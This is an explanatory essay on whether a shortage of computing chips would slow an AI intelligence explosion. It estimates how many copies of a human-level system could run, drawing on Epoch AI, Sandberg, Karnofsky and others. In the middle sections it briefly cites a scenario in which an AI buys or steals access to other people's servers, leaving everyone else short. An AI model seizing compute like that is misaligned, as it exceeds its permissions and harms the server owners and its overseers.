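# Compute Scarcity and the Intelligence Explosion

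## How a shortage of compute could slow an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Good's paragraph and asks how fast such a process could run. David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the idea, similarly describes artificial agents that gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, do so at an accelerating rate, and soon surpass the people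 who made them by orders of magnitude.

Nobody has settled whether the improvement would keep accelerating. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, cautions that gains over a few generations of systems do not imply sustained acceleration, which also depends on how long each generation takes and on the available resources. Computing power is one of those resources, and according to an argument from 2010 or earlier, human-level AI will at first need so much of it that the explosion would have to wait for more chips. Human-level AI here means a system that can do nearly all the thinking work of a skilled person, though writers differ on the exact bar and on whether any system has reached it.

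### Compute and its uses

Compute is short for computing power. The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. Chips from different makers vary a good deal, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the AI computing power of a single Nvidia H100, which performs roughly a million billion FLOP/s in a number format common in AI work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, used this unit to combine chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 8, 2026), and put the world total at more than 15 million. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A total like this approximates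 the installed stock, which is all the AI chips in operation at a given date, rather than the chips added in a quarter or a year.

Developers use compute to train models, to run finished models (inference), and to run experiments. Experiments are trial runs in which researchers test an idea before committing a large training run to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

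A copy is one running instance of a trained model. A trained model is a file of numbers, so duplicating it takes almost no compute, but running each additional copy takes as much as running the first. So, in principle, a developer with one human-level system has as many human-level workers as its chips can run, but no more.

### The argument in steps

Compute is scarce when valuable uses of it go unserved, or cannot bear the price, because there are too few chips. The argument that scarcity would slow an intelligence explosion runs as follows:

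1. The first human-level system needs much of the compute that its makers can obtain.
2. Little compute then remains for further copies.
3. An explosion needs many more copies to do research, or many more experiments, and both take compute.
4. New chips arrive slowly.
5. AI progress therefore keeps to the pace of hardware.

The number of copies of an AI system that a developer can run is the compute it can obtain divided by the compute one copy needs to run at a useful speed, rounded down. Suppose one copy of the first system needs 80 percent of the developer's chips. The developer can then run only one copy, because the remaining 20 percent is too few for a second. If its supply of chips doubles every nine months, it can run a second copy after about six months and twenty copies after three years, when it has sixteen times as many chips. Twenty copies doing research around the clock would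 be useful, but they would hardly transform a field in which many thousands of people already work.

Sandberg (2010) argues in *Why early singularities are softer* that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware its owners can give it, because they can use that hardware to run the AI faster, run a more powerful version, or run more copies in parallel. ("Singularity" is an older and looser word for the upheaval that an intelligence explosion might bring.) An AI without spare hardware cannot grow in any of these ways.

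A shortage of compute could slow an intelligence explosion even if more compute would be very useful. An AI and its makers might benefit enormously from another million chips but be unable to get them yet. This argument is less pessimistic than what Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", in which extra computing power improves performance very little because each further step takes exponentially more of it. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself then gets a return of only log(w), and the process peters out.

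Yudkowsky illustrates self-sustaining growth with the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in the Chicago pile of 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Output doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products, and without them the reaction would have died away. With the same multiplication from prompt neutrons alone, which fission releases immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the scarcity argument, chips that have not yet been manufactured correspond to the late neutrons. The return on investment may be above one, but growth is slow because reinvestment has to wait for those chips. Yudkowsky's explosive scenario corresponds to the reaction with prompt neutrons alone, because the AI reinvests its gains without waiting for new chip factories. It does this by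 rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing access to orders of magnitude more hardware. The scarcity argument therefore depends on those faster routes being mostly closed.

Chips arrive slowly only in comparison with software, which a developer can install on every machine it controls within a day or so. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is extremely fast for heavy industry. Progress at the pace of hardware could still be fast enough to disrupt many plans.

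The list omits the premise that r stays constant. Software efficiency, the AI performance a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute, can rise. If researchers learn to run the same system on half the chips, N doubles without any new chips. An explosion driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics doubt that one could go far, because ideas must eventually be tested in compute-intensive experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection.

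Training complicates the premise about the first system's needs. Sandberg's summary covers only the compute needed to run an AI, but a system may need most of a developer's chips for training and far fewer for inference, and once training ends, those chips are free. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if building AIs is the bottleneck, getting past it frees hardware to run many fast copies. The scarcity argument is therefore much stronger if the system needs a lot of compute to run than if it needs a lot only for training.

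### Two meanings of "monopolising compute"

A compute shortage can prevent an AI system from running copies of itself, if the system is so large that running it once fills the available machines. An owner can also create a shortage for rivals by buying up the chips they need.

If running one copy of the most capable system takes nearly all the compute its developer has (r is close to C), the developer can do little beyond running that one copy, which slows its own progress. If compute is scarce because the developer has bought up the chips, the shortage slows its rivals. It may well speed up the developer, because the purchase raises C for the project that can make the best use of the chips. These two kinds of shortage can occur separately. A compact system might run in thousands of copies on one firm's machines while competitors struggled to get chips, and any intelligence explosion would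 then happen inside that firm. Alternatively, a giant system could fill every machine its developer can obtain while other companies still have ample hardware for their own systems.

The argument that there will be few copies of the first system rests only on the system's size. Its owner could buy more compute to run more copies, at least until the owner runs short of money or willing sellers. Yudkowsky's AI that buys or steals access to other people's servers is an extreme example, since it gets the compute it needs by leaving everyone else short.

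An AI system may use all of its developer's machines and still use a small share of the world's. The chips a company owns are also a poor guide to the chips it can run on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference, and distinguishes this from the compute they own. A developer that owns few chips can rent more, so a chip owner who wanted to deny rivals compute would also have to control the rental market.

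### Early arrival and late arrival

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg presented the argument at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. They began from a popular forecast, versions of which *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) attributes to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge, among others. According to the forecast, hardware more powerful than the human brain will be inexpensive within several decades, and the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Sandberg found the premise about hardware fairly plausible. Critics usually attack the premise about software, because people could have powerful hardware without knowing how to make an AI run on it.

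The evidence the two men reviewed was mixed. Better hardware had brought large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, but software improvements often seemed to bring bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved to match. Sandberg suspected that serial bottlenecks were the reason. The necessary inventions are rare, and researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before moving on to the next, so ten thousand people working for one year would probably not achieve more than a thousand people working for ten.

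What happens when human-level AI arrives depends on which input was holding it back. If it was hardware, researchers already have the software, more or less, and build a human-level system as soon as they can afford the hardware. Sandberg expected such a project to run near the limit of its resources, on a future equivalent of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer then being prepared for an American government laboratory. Hardly any computing power would be left for copies. In this case, human-level AI arrives early and the explosion is gradual, growing at first only as fast as Moore's law, the long-standing tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

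Now suppose that software is the obstacle. Hardware keeps improving for years after it could run a human-level system, because nobody knows how to write one. Human-level AI arrives late, but the explosion is sharp because the hardware's owners can then run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones.

Those surplus machines are a hardware overhang. The forecasting project AI Impacts, in *Hardware overhang*, defines this as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is ready. If the owners turn that hardware over to AI, there will probably be many powerful systems as soon as there is one. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be very expensive and will therefore stay rare.

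If hardware capacity doubles every T years, and the AI software arrives D years after the hardware could first have run a single copy, the hardware's owners can run about 2^(D/T) copies on the first day. With no delay, they can run one. With a ten-year delay, they can run 32 if capacity doubles every two years, or about ten thousand if it doubles every nine months and keeps up that pace for the whole decade. Much of the dispute over scarcity is about the length of this delay, which nobody can observe in advance.

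Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that human-level AI will arrive both late and smoothly. That seems a little too strong, because it assumes that hardware keeps growing throughout the wait. If chip progress had stalled at roughly the level that one human-level system needs, a late arrival would come with no surplus compute. Since 2010, developers have also started designing systems to fit the compute they can buy, so additional chips tend to go into larger systems instead of accumulating until the software is ready. That makes a large overhang less likely than the two-case picture suggests, though chips in use for other work can still be reassigned.

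Sandberg also included "Hardware demands vs. available hardware" in a list of seven factors that might limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, along with others such as the rate of economic growth and the gathering of empirical information. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), reproduces the list to refute it. So even some people who expected an explosion suspected that scarce hardware could limit it.

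### Whether scarcity would last

A gradual explosion gives people time to respond, which has made compute scarcity attractive as a policy. Sandberg considered an explosion that arrived late and abruptly dangerous, because it would catch most societies unprepared and reward whoever moved first at the expense of safety. He wondered about slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to. Others concluded that it might be good to advance AI as fast as possible, because the smartest systems would then always need nearly all of the world's hardware, and no backlog of chips would be available when a breakthrough came. According to If Anyone Builds It, Sam Altman of OpenAI gave this as a reason for speed in 2023 and then rushed to build dramatically more hardware. Building more hardware undoes the benefit of moving quickly, since it enlarges the stock that was supposed to stay fully used.

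Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument is bad in any case. They suspect that intelligence has thresholds beyond which small gains have very large effects. An AI that needs a considerable share of the world's compute might still be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand faster successors. They see room for improvement because a modern data center draws as much electricity as a small city, while a human draws about as much as a large light bulb. This comparison shows that physics permits far more efficient thinking, but the scarcity argument is entirely about how long engineers or AIs would take to achieve it, which can't be inferred from the comparison.

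Participants in an online debate about AI forecasts discussed much the same issue. One granted that a program with humanlike abilities might be so bloated that it ran only on massive server farms, and so might be unable to set off an explosion, but doubted that this would last. This participant argued that programmers can slim down a bloated program, that each gain in efficiency helps them find the next, and that hardware exceeding human capacity would come soon after powerful AI, if it had not come already. The participant added that scenarios with "sustained scarcity" also tend to require AI to develop surprisingly quickly. Another participant objected that this sounded like a summary of long experience with something no one had ever experienced. The reply was that the experience was of people trying to work out consistent scenarios, who usually ended up placing human-level AI early, before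 hardware could advance much further.

This is thin evidence about the future, since it describes the habits of people who write scenarios. It does agree with Shulman and Sandberg's early case, in which compute is scarce because the software arrived before cheap hardware. The remark about bloated programs also reveals the weak point in the argument, because engineers have the strongest reason to make a program more efficient when its first version uses a lot of compute. Scarcity would last only if something offset or prevented those efficiency gains. Demand for compute might grow as fast as efficiency does, or developers might lack the chips to run the experiments that the gains depend on.

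### The "first system" as a simplification

The discussion so far has assumed that one developer builds human-level AI at a single moment. This is probably too simple. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicts a "soft takeoff", in which many sectors of society adjust to AI gradually, but allows that a single project might still race ahead. Yudkowsky describes a similar possibility, the "intelligence combustion", and attributes the rough view to the economist Robin Hanson. In this scenario, the earliest and most expensive AIs do a small part of the world's thinking, their share rises as they become cheaper, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science.

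The scarcity argument begins with a human-level system that takes a lot of compute to run. If AI approaches human level gradually, earlier systems that fall short in some respects may need little enough compute to run in large numbers, and could speed up AI research well before anyone builds that system. If several developers reach human level at about the same time, the world's chips will already be divided among them, and each developer will be limited to its own share plus whatever it can rent. One developer might have enough compute to run only a single copy of its best system, while a competitor with more efficient software ran hundreds.

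## How many copies the first human-level system could run

Training a recent language model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it, so developers who have assembled enough chips for training have far more than a single copy needs. If the first human-level system resembles these models, its developers will have a large workforce of copies as soon as training ends.

### Why training takes so much more

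Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word each. The numbers that make up a model are called parameters. To generate a token, the chips multiply each parameter by an incoming value and add the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP for each token. (N counts parameters here, not copies.)

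Training repeats this calculation for every token of the training data. It also works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the next prediction. The backward step costs about twice as much as the forward one, because the chips have to trace the error both to the parameters of each layer and to the values that entered the layer. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens of data. Dividing the cost of training by the cost of generating one token gives

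6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The compute used to train a model could generate three times as many tokens as it was trained on. That number depends on the amount of training data and not on the model's size, because making a model bigger increases the compute needed for training and for generating each token in the same proportion.

Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. By these formulas, the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and needs 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token, so its training compute could generate 45 trillion tokens.

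The amount of work this represents depends on how many tokens a working day takes. In October 2025, Epoch AI used two rates to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. One is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens cover 188 million working days, or about 510,000 years of work with no days off. The other is based on software tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to compare models with people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day. At that rate, the same 45 trillion tokens cover about 15,000 to 150,000 years of work. The second rate is probably the better guide because it is based on the tokens a model actually uses to do a task, but it covers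 only software work, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

A worker-year measures total work, so the number of workers running at once depends on how fast the chips generate tokens. If the training run lasted 100 days, a common length, the same chips could generate 450 billion tokens a day. That would be enough to run 1.9 million workers at 240,000 tokens a day each, or 56,000 at 8 million.

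Larger models usually need more data, which makes the surplus grow. According to a well-known rule of thumb, developers get the most from their training compute with about 20 tokens of data per parameter. 3D then becomes 60N, so the training compute for a model ten times the size could generate ten times as many tokens. The surplus would shrink if systems could learn from as little data as people do. A system that reached human level after a billion tokens, probably more language than most people hear in a lifetime, would have used only enough compute to generate 3 billion. That is 34 worker-years at the lower rate and about one at the highest. Its makers might still own a huge stock of chips, bought to train systems that needed more data, but having enough compute to train the system would no longer guarantee them a workforce.

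### What the derivation assumes

The calculation assumes that chips are as efficient in generation as in training, but they are usually less efficient. They process long stretches of text in parallel during training, but generate each copy's tokens one after another and are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory. Epoch AI assumed that chips running finished models achieve only 5 to 30 percent of their nominal speed. If chips ran at 40 percent of nominal speed in training and 10 percent in generation, they would generate about 11 trillion tokens in the time the training took, rather than 45 trillion.

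It also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If N stands for the active parameters in both formulas, the answer is still 3D, but the chips must hold all the parameters in memory.

Reinforcement learning could either increase or decrease the number of workers. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. This adds to the training compute without changing the compute needed to generate each token, so if it doubled the training compute, that compute could generate 6D tokens instead of 3D. But models trained this way tend to reason at length before they answer, so each task takes more tokens.

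The 2N figure leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. The amount is negligible for a short exchange but can be considerable for an agent that has been working for hours.

Finally, a count based only on the chips used in the final training run understates how many the developer has, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that final runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. But the developer may not want to use all its chips to run copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* disputes the common assumption that millions of copies of a digital researcher will run on the cluster that trained it. This objection has force in an intelligence explosion, because the next training run and the experiments leading up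 to it also need chips. Using half the chips for copies instead of all of them would halve the number of copies, which is a small correction compared with the other uncertainties.

### Published counts, 2022 to 2025

Holden Karnofsky made one of the best-known estimates in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He drew on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated AI's compute needs partly from the human brain. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The training compute could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky called this a bounding exercise and cautioned against expecting a single system from a single enormous run.

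His answer is about 600 times the 510,000 worker-years of the Llama example because training compute grows much faster than the compute needed to run a copy. His training run is about 160,000 times as large as Llama's, while each of his copies uses only about 86 times as much compute per second as Llama would at the pace of human thought. His copies also work around the clock, which reduces the count by a factor of three.

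Other writers started from real models. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which implies chips delivering 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, those chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. He expected the number of copies to rise tenfold with each of the next two generations.

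A calculation that circulated online in 2024 estimated the number of copies from the throughput of actual chips. An Nvidia H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, and Meta trained Llama 3 on clusters of about 24,000 H100s. One such cluster could run 1.6 million copies at 30 tokens a second each, or 1.2 million at 40. The throughput is plausible for short texts, since it corresponds to about 28 percent of the chip's nominal speed. Readers objected that long texts would exhaust the chips' memory well before they reached that throughput.

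In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario forecast, projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its compute. The forecast assumes large efficiency gains along the way.

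Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is the most careful of this group because it started from one company's reported computing capacity. Press reports suggested that OpenAI used the equivalent of 480,000 H100s to run models, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch checked this range against usage of about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus 25% more from software that calls the model directly, which came to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch's median estimate was 19 trillion.

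Assuming 240,000 tokens per worker per working day gives about 80 million workers, and assuming 800,000 to 8 million tokens gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch combined the two approaches into an estimate with a median of 7 million workers and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the AI can already do. GPT-5 could not take over 7 million people's jobs, but the available hardware could have run the equivalent of 7 million workers if a model capable of those jobs had used the same number of tokens.

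Epoch compared its estimate of 7 million workers with the result of an older method, which divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. Estimates of the brain's power vary by orders of magnitude, and Epoch used 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the ratio is actually 70. The 100,000 figure also assumes that brains run 24 hours a day, while Epoch's estimate assumes an eight-hour workday. With eight-hour days for both, the older method would give about 350,000 workers and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20, which is small for two methods with so little in common.

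01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the whole world could support 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026. This is close to Epoch's 7 million for OpenAI alone only by coincidence. The blog assumed that each worker produces 57.6 million output tokens per month, or about 2.9 million per working day, and one of its three methods was based on how many such workers the revenue of AI providers would pay for. An online survey of methods found populations ranging from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Averaging such estimates is not much use, since the simple average of the survey's figures was 2.8 billion but fell to 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest.

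### Memory and the physical size of a copy

The main early argument for expecting few copies was that each would need a lot of physical hardware. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak challenged the idea that people can clone an AI as often as they like. He wrote that the models of 2022 already needed dozens of chips just to store their parameters and that later models would need more, so making many copies would be hard.

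This is a serious obstacle to running the first copy and a much smaller one to running the thousandth. Copies of the same model can share one set of parameters. The chip reads a parameter from memory once and applies it to the next token of many copies at the same time. What each copy needs for itself is working memory, called the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text that the copy has read or written so far. If the chips have total memory M, the parameters take up W, and each copy's cache takes up K, the number of copies that fit is

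(M − W) ÷ K

The parameters take up a fixed amount of memory, so adding memory increases the space left for tokens more than proportionally. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, ran 384 agent sessions at once on two generations of Nvidia chips in *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. The newer chips had 50 percent more fast memory, but their working set was almost twice as large, at 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. This would be expected if the parameters filled a little under half of the older chips' memory.

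The cache can still become the limit. Suppose a human-level system had 100 trillion parameters, a figure some people give for the brain, at one byte each. If each copy's cache were only 1 percent of that size, it would take up a terabyte. A million copies would then need about ten million chips with 100 gigabytes each. Each stored set of parameters would add only about a thousand chips. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so on this assumption a million copies would take up much of the world's supply.

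Each copy's cache slows generation as well as taking up memory. To generate each new token, the chip has to read that copy's cache, and this read serves no other copy. As the text grows longer, the arithmetic units spend more of their time idle. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agents differ substantially in how much memory capacity and bandwidth they need per unit of arithmetic, depending on the task and the design of the model. An estimate of the number of copies based only on FLOP can therefore be too high or too low.

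The number of AI agents a chip can run depends on more than its arithmetic speed. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many a machine can run at once at acceptable speeds. On this benchmark, with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA reports 57.5 concurrent agents per chip for its GB300 system and 1.4 for the older H200. NVIDIA is reporting on its own products, but the fortyfold gap is far larger than the difference in the chips' arithmetic speed. The GB300 chips come in racks of 72 with fast links between them, so they can pool their memory.

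In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI responds by adding memory and the links between chips to the measure of a chip's capacity. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Memory limits the number of copies, but chip designers have been easing that limit faster than they have been adding arithmetic capacity.

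### The 2026 estimate

In Epoch AI's newer count, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, published in October 2026, Li and Bye (2026) started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. This is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could equip, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind current coding assistants.

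Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on the most capable models. Each agent could work all 168 hours of the week, compared with about 40 for a full-time employee, so one agent would work the hours of 4.2 employees, and all of them together would work the hours of roughly 140 to 700 million. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, and they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

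These totals are much larger than the 2025 estimate of 7 million partly because they measure something different. They cover the whole industry's hardware, including chips not yet made, and are calculated as if all of it were available for agents, though delays in building data centers could leave some of it idle. They also count hours, whereas the 2025 estimate tried to count the work of a human employee, so an agent counts in full in these totals even if it takes three hours to do an hour's work or does it badly.

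| Estimate | What it counts | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Copies, each running for a year | The chips behind a 10^30 FLOP training run | About 300 million |
| Davidson | Copies at once, 10 tokens a second | GPT-4's training chips | 300,000 |
| 2024 online calculation | Copies at once, 30 tokens a second | 24,000 H100s | 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Human-equivalent workers | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
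| Epoch AI, brain-based alternative | Human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s | The same | About 100,000 |
| 01.me | Digital employees | World, early 2026 | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye | Agents at once, leading models | Memory shipped 2025 to 2027, worldwide | 33 to 171 million |

These figures differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how many chips are available and how much compute each worker uses. Even the lowest is much larger than the research staff of any AI company.

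### If human-level work takes enormous inference

A better argument for few copies is that the first human-level system will need a vast number of tokens, even if each one is cheap. Its developers may reach human level only by using every aid at once, including long chains of reasoning, many attempts at each step, and other models to check the results. Davidson expected that AI would at first be able to perform every task only with a huge amount of compute for each one, so the AI workforce would start out smaller than the human one.

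Barak estimated that simulating a person might take 100,000 to a million tokens an hour. A person speaks about 200 tokens a minute, or roughly 10,000 an hour. A model that imitates a person must also generate the thoughts behind the words, and to be reliable it may have to produce 10 to 100 attempts and select the best. AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system, for example, generated millions of candidate solutions and filtered them down to ten. Over eight hours, Barak's estimate comes to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, the same range that Epoch AI later got from GPT-5's performance on METR's tasks. The agreement is encouraging, although both ranges are a factor of ten wide.

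Barak worried more about the cost of copies than about their number. He estimated that a model with ten trillion parameters would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour to run as a simulated worker at the hardware prices of the time, which is more than most employers would pay. But by his formula, the same model would cost about $50 billion to train, and that sum would buy 50 to 500 million hours of work, or roughly 17,000 to 170,000 worker-years. So even by this sceptical calculation, the developer could run a large number of copies if it had work for them that was worth the expense, as AI research might well be.

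If tokens per task rise by a factor of 100 and nothing else changes, the number of workers falls by the same factor. The table below applies this to the 45 trillion tokens in the Llama example and to the 19 trillion a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025.

| Tokens per working day | Worker-years from 45 trillion tokens | Workers at once on 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 510,000 | 79 million |
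| 800,000 | 150,000 | 24 million |
| 8 million | 15,000 | 2.4 million |
| 80 million | 1,500 | 240,000 |
| 800 million | 150 | 24,000 |

A hundredfold rise in the compute needed per task would cut Epoch's median estimate from 7 million AI workers to 70,000, and the bottom of its interval from 400,000 to 4,000. Epoch estimated that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. The rise could therefore shrink the AI workforce from far larger than the human one to about the same size. That would slow an intelligence explosion considerably, at least until each task needed less compute or the developer rented more chips.

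Reports on use in 2026 suggest that token consumption has risen, but by much less than a hundredfold. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* treats the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per human working day as the benchmark to watch, and calls the true figure one of the less measured variables in such forecasts. Based on what users pay, a day of analyst-type work with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 takes roughly 7 to 30 million tokens. That is at or above the top of Epoch's range for GPT-5, though many of those tokens are repeated input, which takes far less compute to process than new output.

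However, heavy inference could not easily reduce the count to a single copy. One instance generating 100 tokens a second produces 8.6 million tokens a day. A "single copy" that used 80 percent of OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would have to consist of nearly 1.8 million instances running in parallel. It would be an organisation, with a great deal of room to reassign instances or do the same work with fewer of them.

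The alternative is a single instance of a much larger model. The model would need about 460 quadrillion active parameters, over a million times as many as GPT-5 probably had, to use 80 percent of OpenAI's 2025 inference compute at 100 tokens a second. Training it on even 15 trillion tokens would take the same chips thousands of years. In general, a system so big that its developer can run only one copy at a time is also too big for that developer to train, unless it learns from very little data. This is the main reason to doubt the premise that one copy of the first human-level system will need all of its developer's compute. The premise made sense in 2010, when researchers imagined writing a human-level program and then looking for a computer big enough to run it, but a system that learns from trillions of tokens already needs a big computer for training.

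### Agent teams in 2026

Developers already run their best models in large teams, which gives some evidence about how memory and inference behave at scale. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026). Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already seen, because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. The server can reuse stored results instead of recalculating them, so rereading takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory. Downing links this to the worsening shortage of memory chips.

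SemiAnalysis describes sessions in which one agent launches several short-lived sub-agents, each starting with a fresh context. The demand for memory comes in bursts, and the long conversations take up so much of the chips' fast memory that servers have to move part of the cache to slower memory. But the sessions share a lot of text, and the server can store the results for that text once. A team of a hundred agents may therefore need much less than a hundred times the memory of one, if its members work from the same material.

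Demand is high enough that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes a shortage as likely if current trends continue, particularly for agents that work with long contexts. The shortage would occur even with millions of copies running, because of how many people and companies want to run them rather than the size of each copy.

A large number of agents also does not amount to the same number of workers. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index. If a system that met such a standard needed a standing team of a hundred of today's leading agents for each worker, the memory shipped through 2027 would support between 330,000 and 1.7 million such workers across all developers worldwide.

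## How better software lets the same chips do more

The earlier counts of how many copies of a model would fit on the chips assumed that the model stays the same. But within months, developers of an expensive model usually find a way to get the same results with less compute. A human-level system that needed all of its owner's chips on the first day would therefore probably not need them all for long. How long depends on how fast efficiency improves, and on whether the improvements extend to the kind of work that an intelligence explosion requires.

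### Smaller models that match larger ones

In distillation, developers use a large model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. Ordinary training shows a model only the token that came next in a text. A teacher supplies a probability for every token that could have come next, perhaps 60 percent for one, 15 percent for another and tiny probabilities for thousands more, and training brings the student's probabilities close to the teacher's. Each token of text then carries much more information, so a small model can learn more than it would without the teacher. In a simpler version, the teacher writes solutions to problems and the student trains on them.

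Suppose the teacher has a trillion active parameters and the student has 50 billion. At two operations per parameter, the teacher needs 2 trillion FLOP for each token and the student needs 100 billion. Training the student on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, and computing the teacher's probabilities for those tokens takes another 2 × 10^25. Each token that the student generates in the teacher's place saves 1.9 trillion FLOP, so the savings match the compute used for distillation after about 12 trillion tokens. That is about 15 hours of use at the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. The same arithmetic capacity can then run 20 times as many copies, though the gain is smaller if the student is not as good as the teacher. The student will tend to do worse on rare facts and unusual problems because it has less room to store them.

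Better training methods also shrink models, though by less than they cut training compute. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6N × 20N FLOP, or 120N². If a new method reaches the same ability with a quarter of the training compute, and the developer keeps to the rule, N falls by half, so the same chips can run only twice as many copies.

Developers who expect to run a great many copies of a model can save compute overall by breaking the rule and training a small model for far longer. This uses training compute inefficiently, but each copy then takes less compute to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

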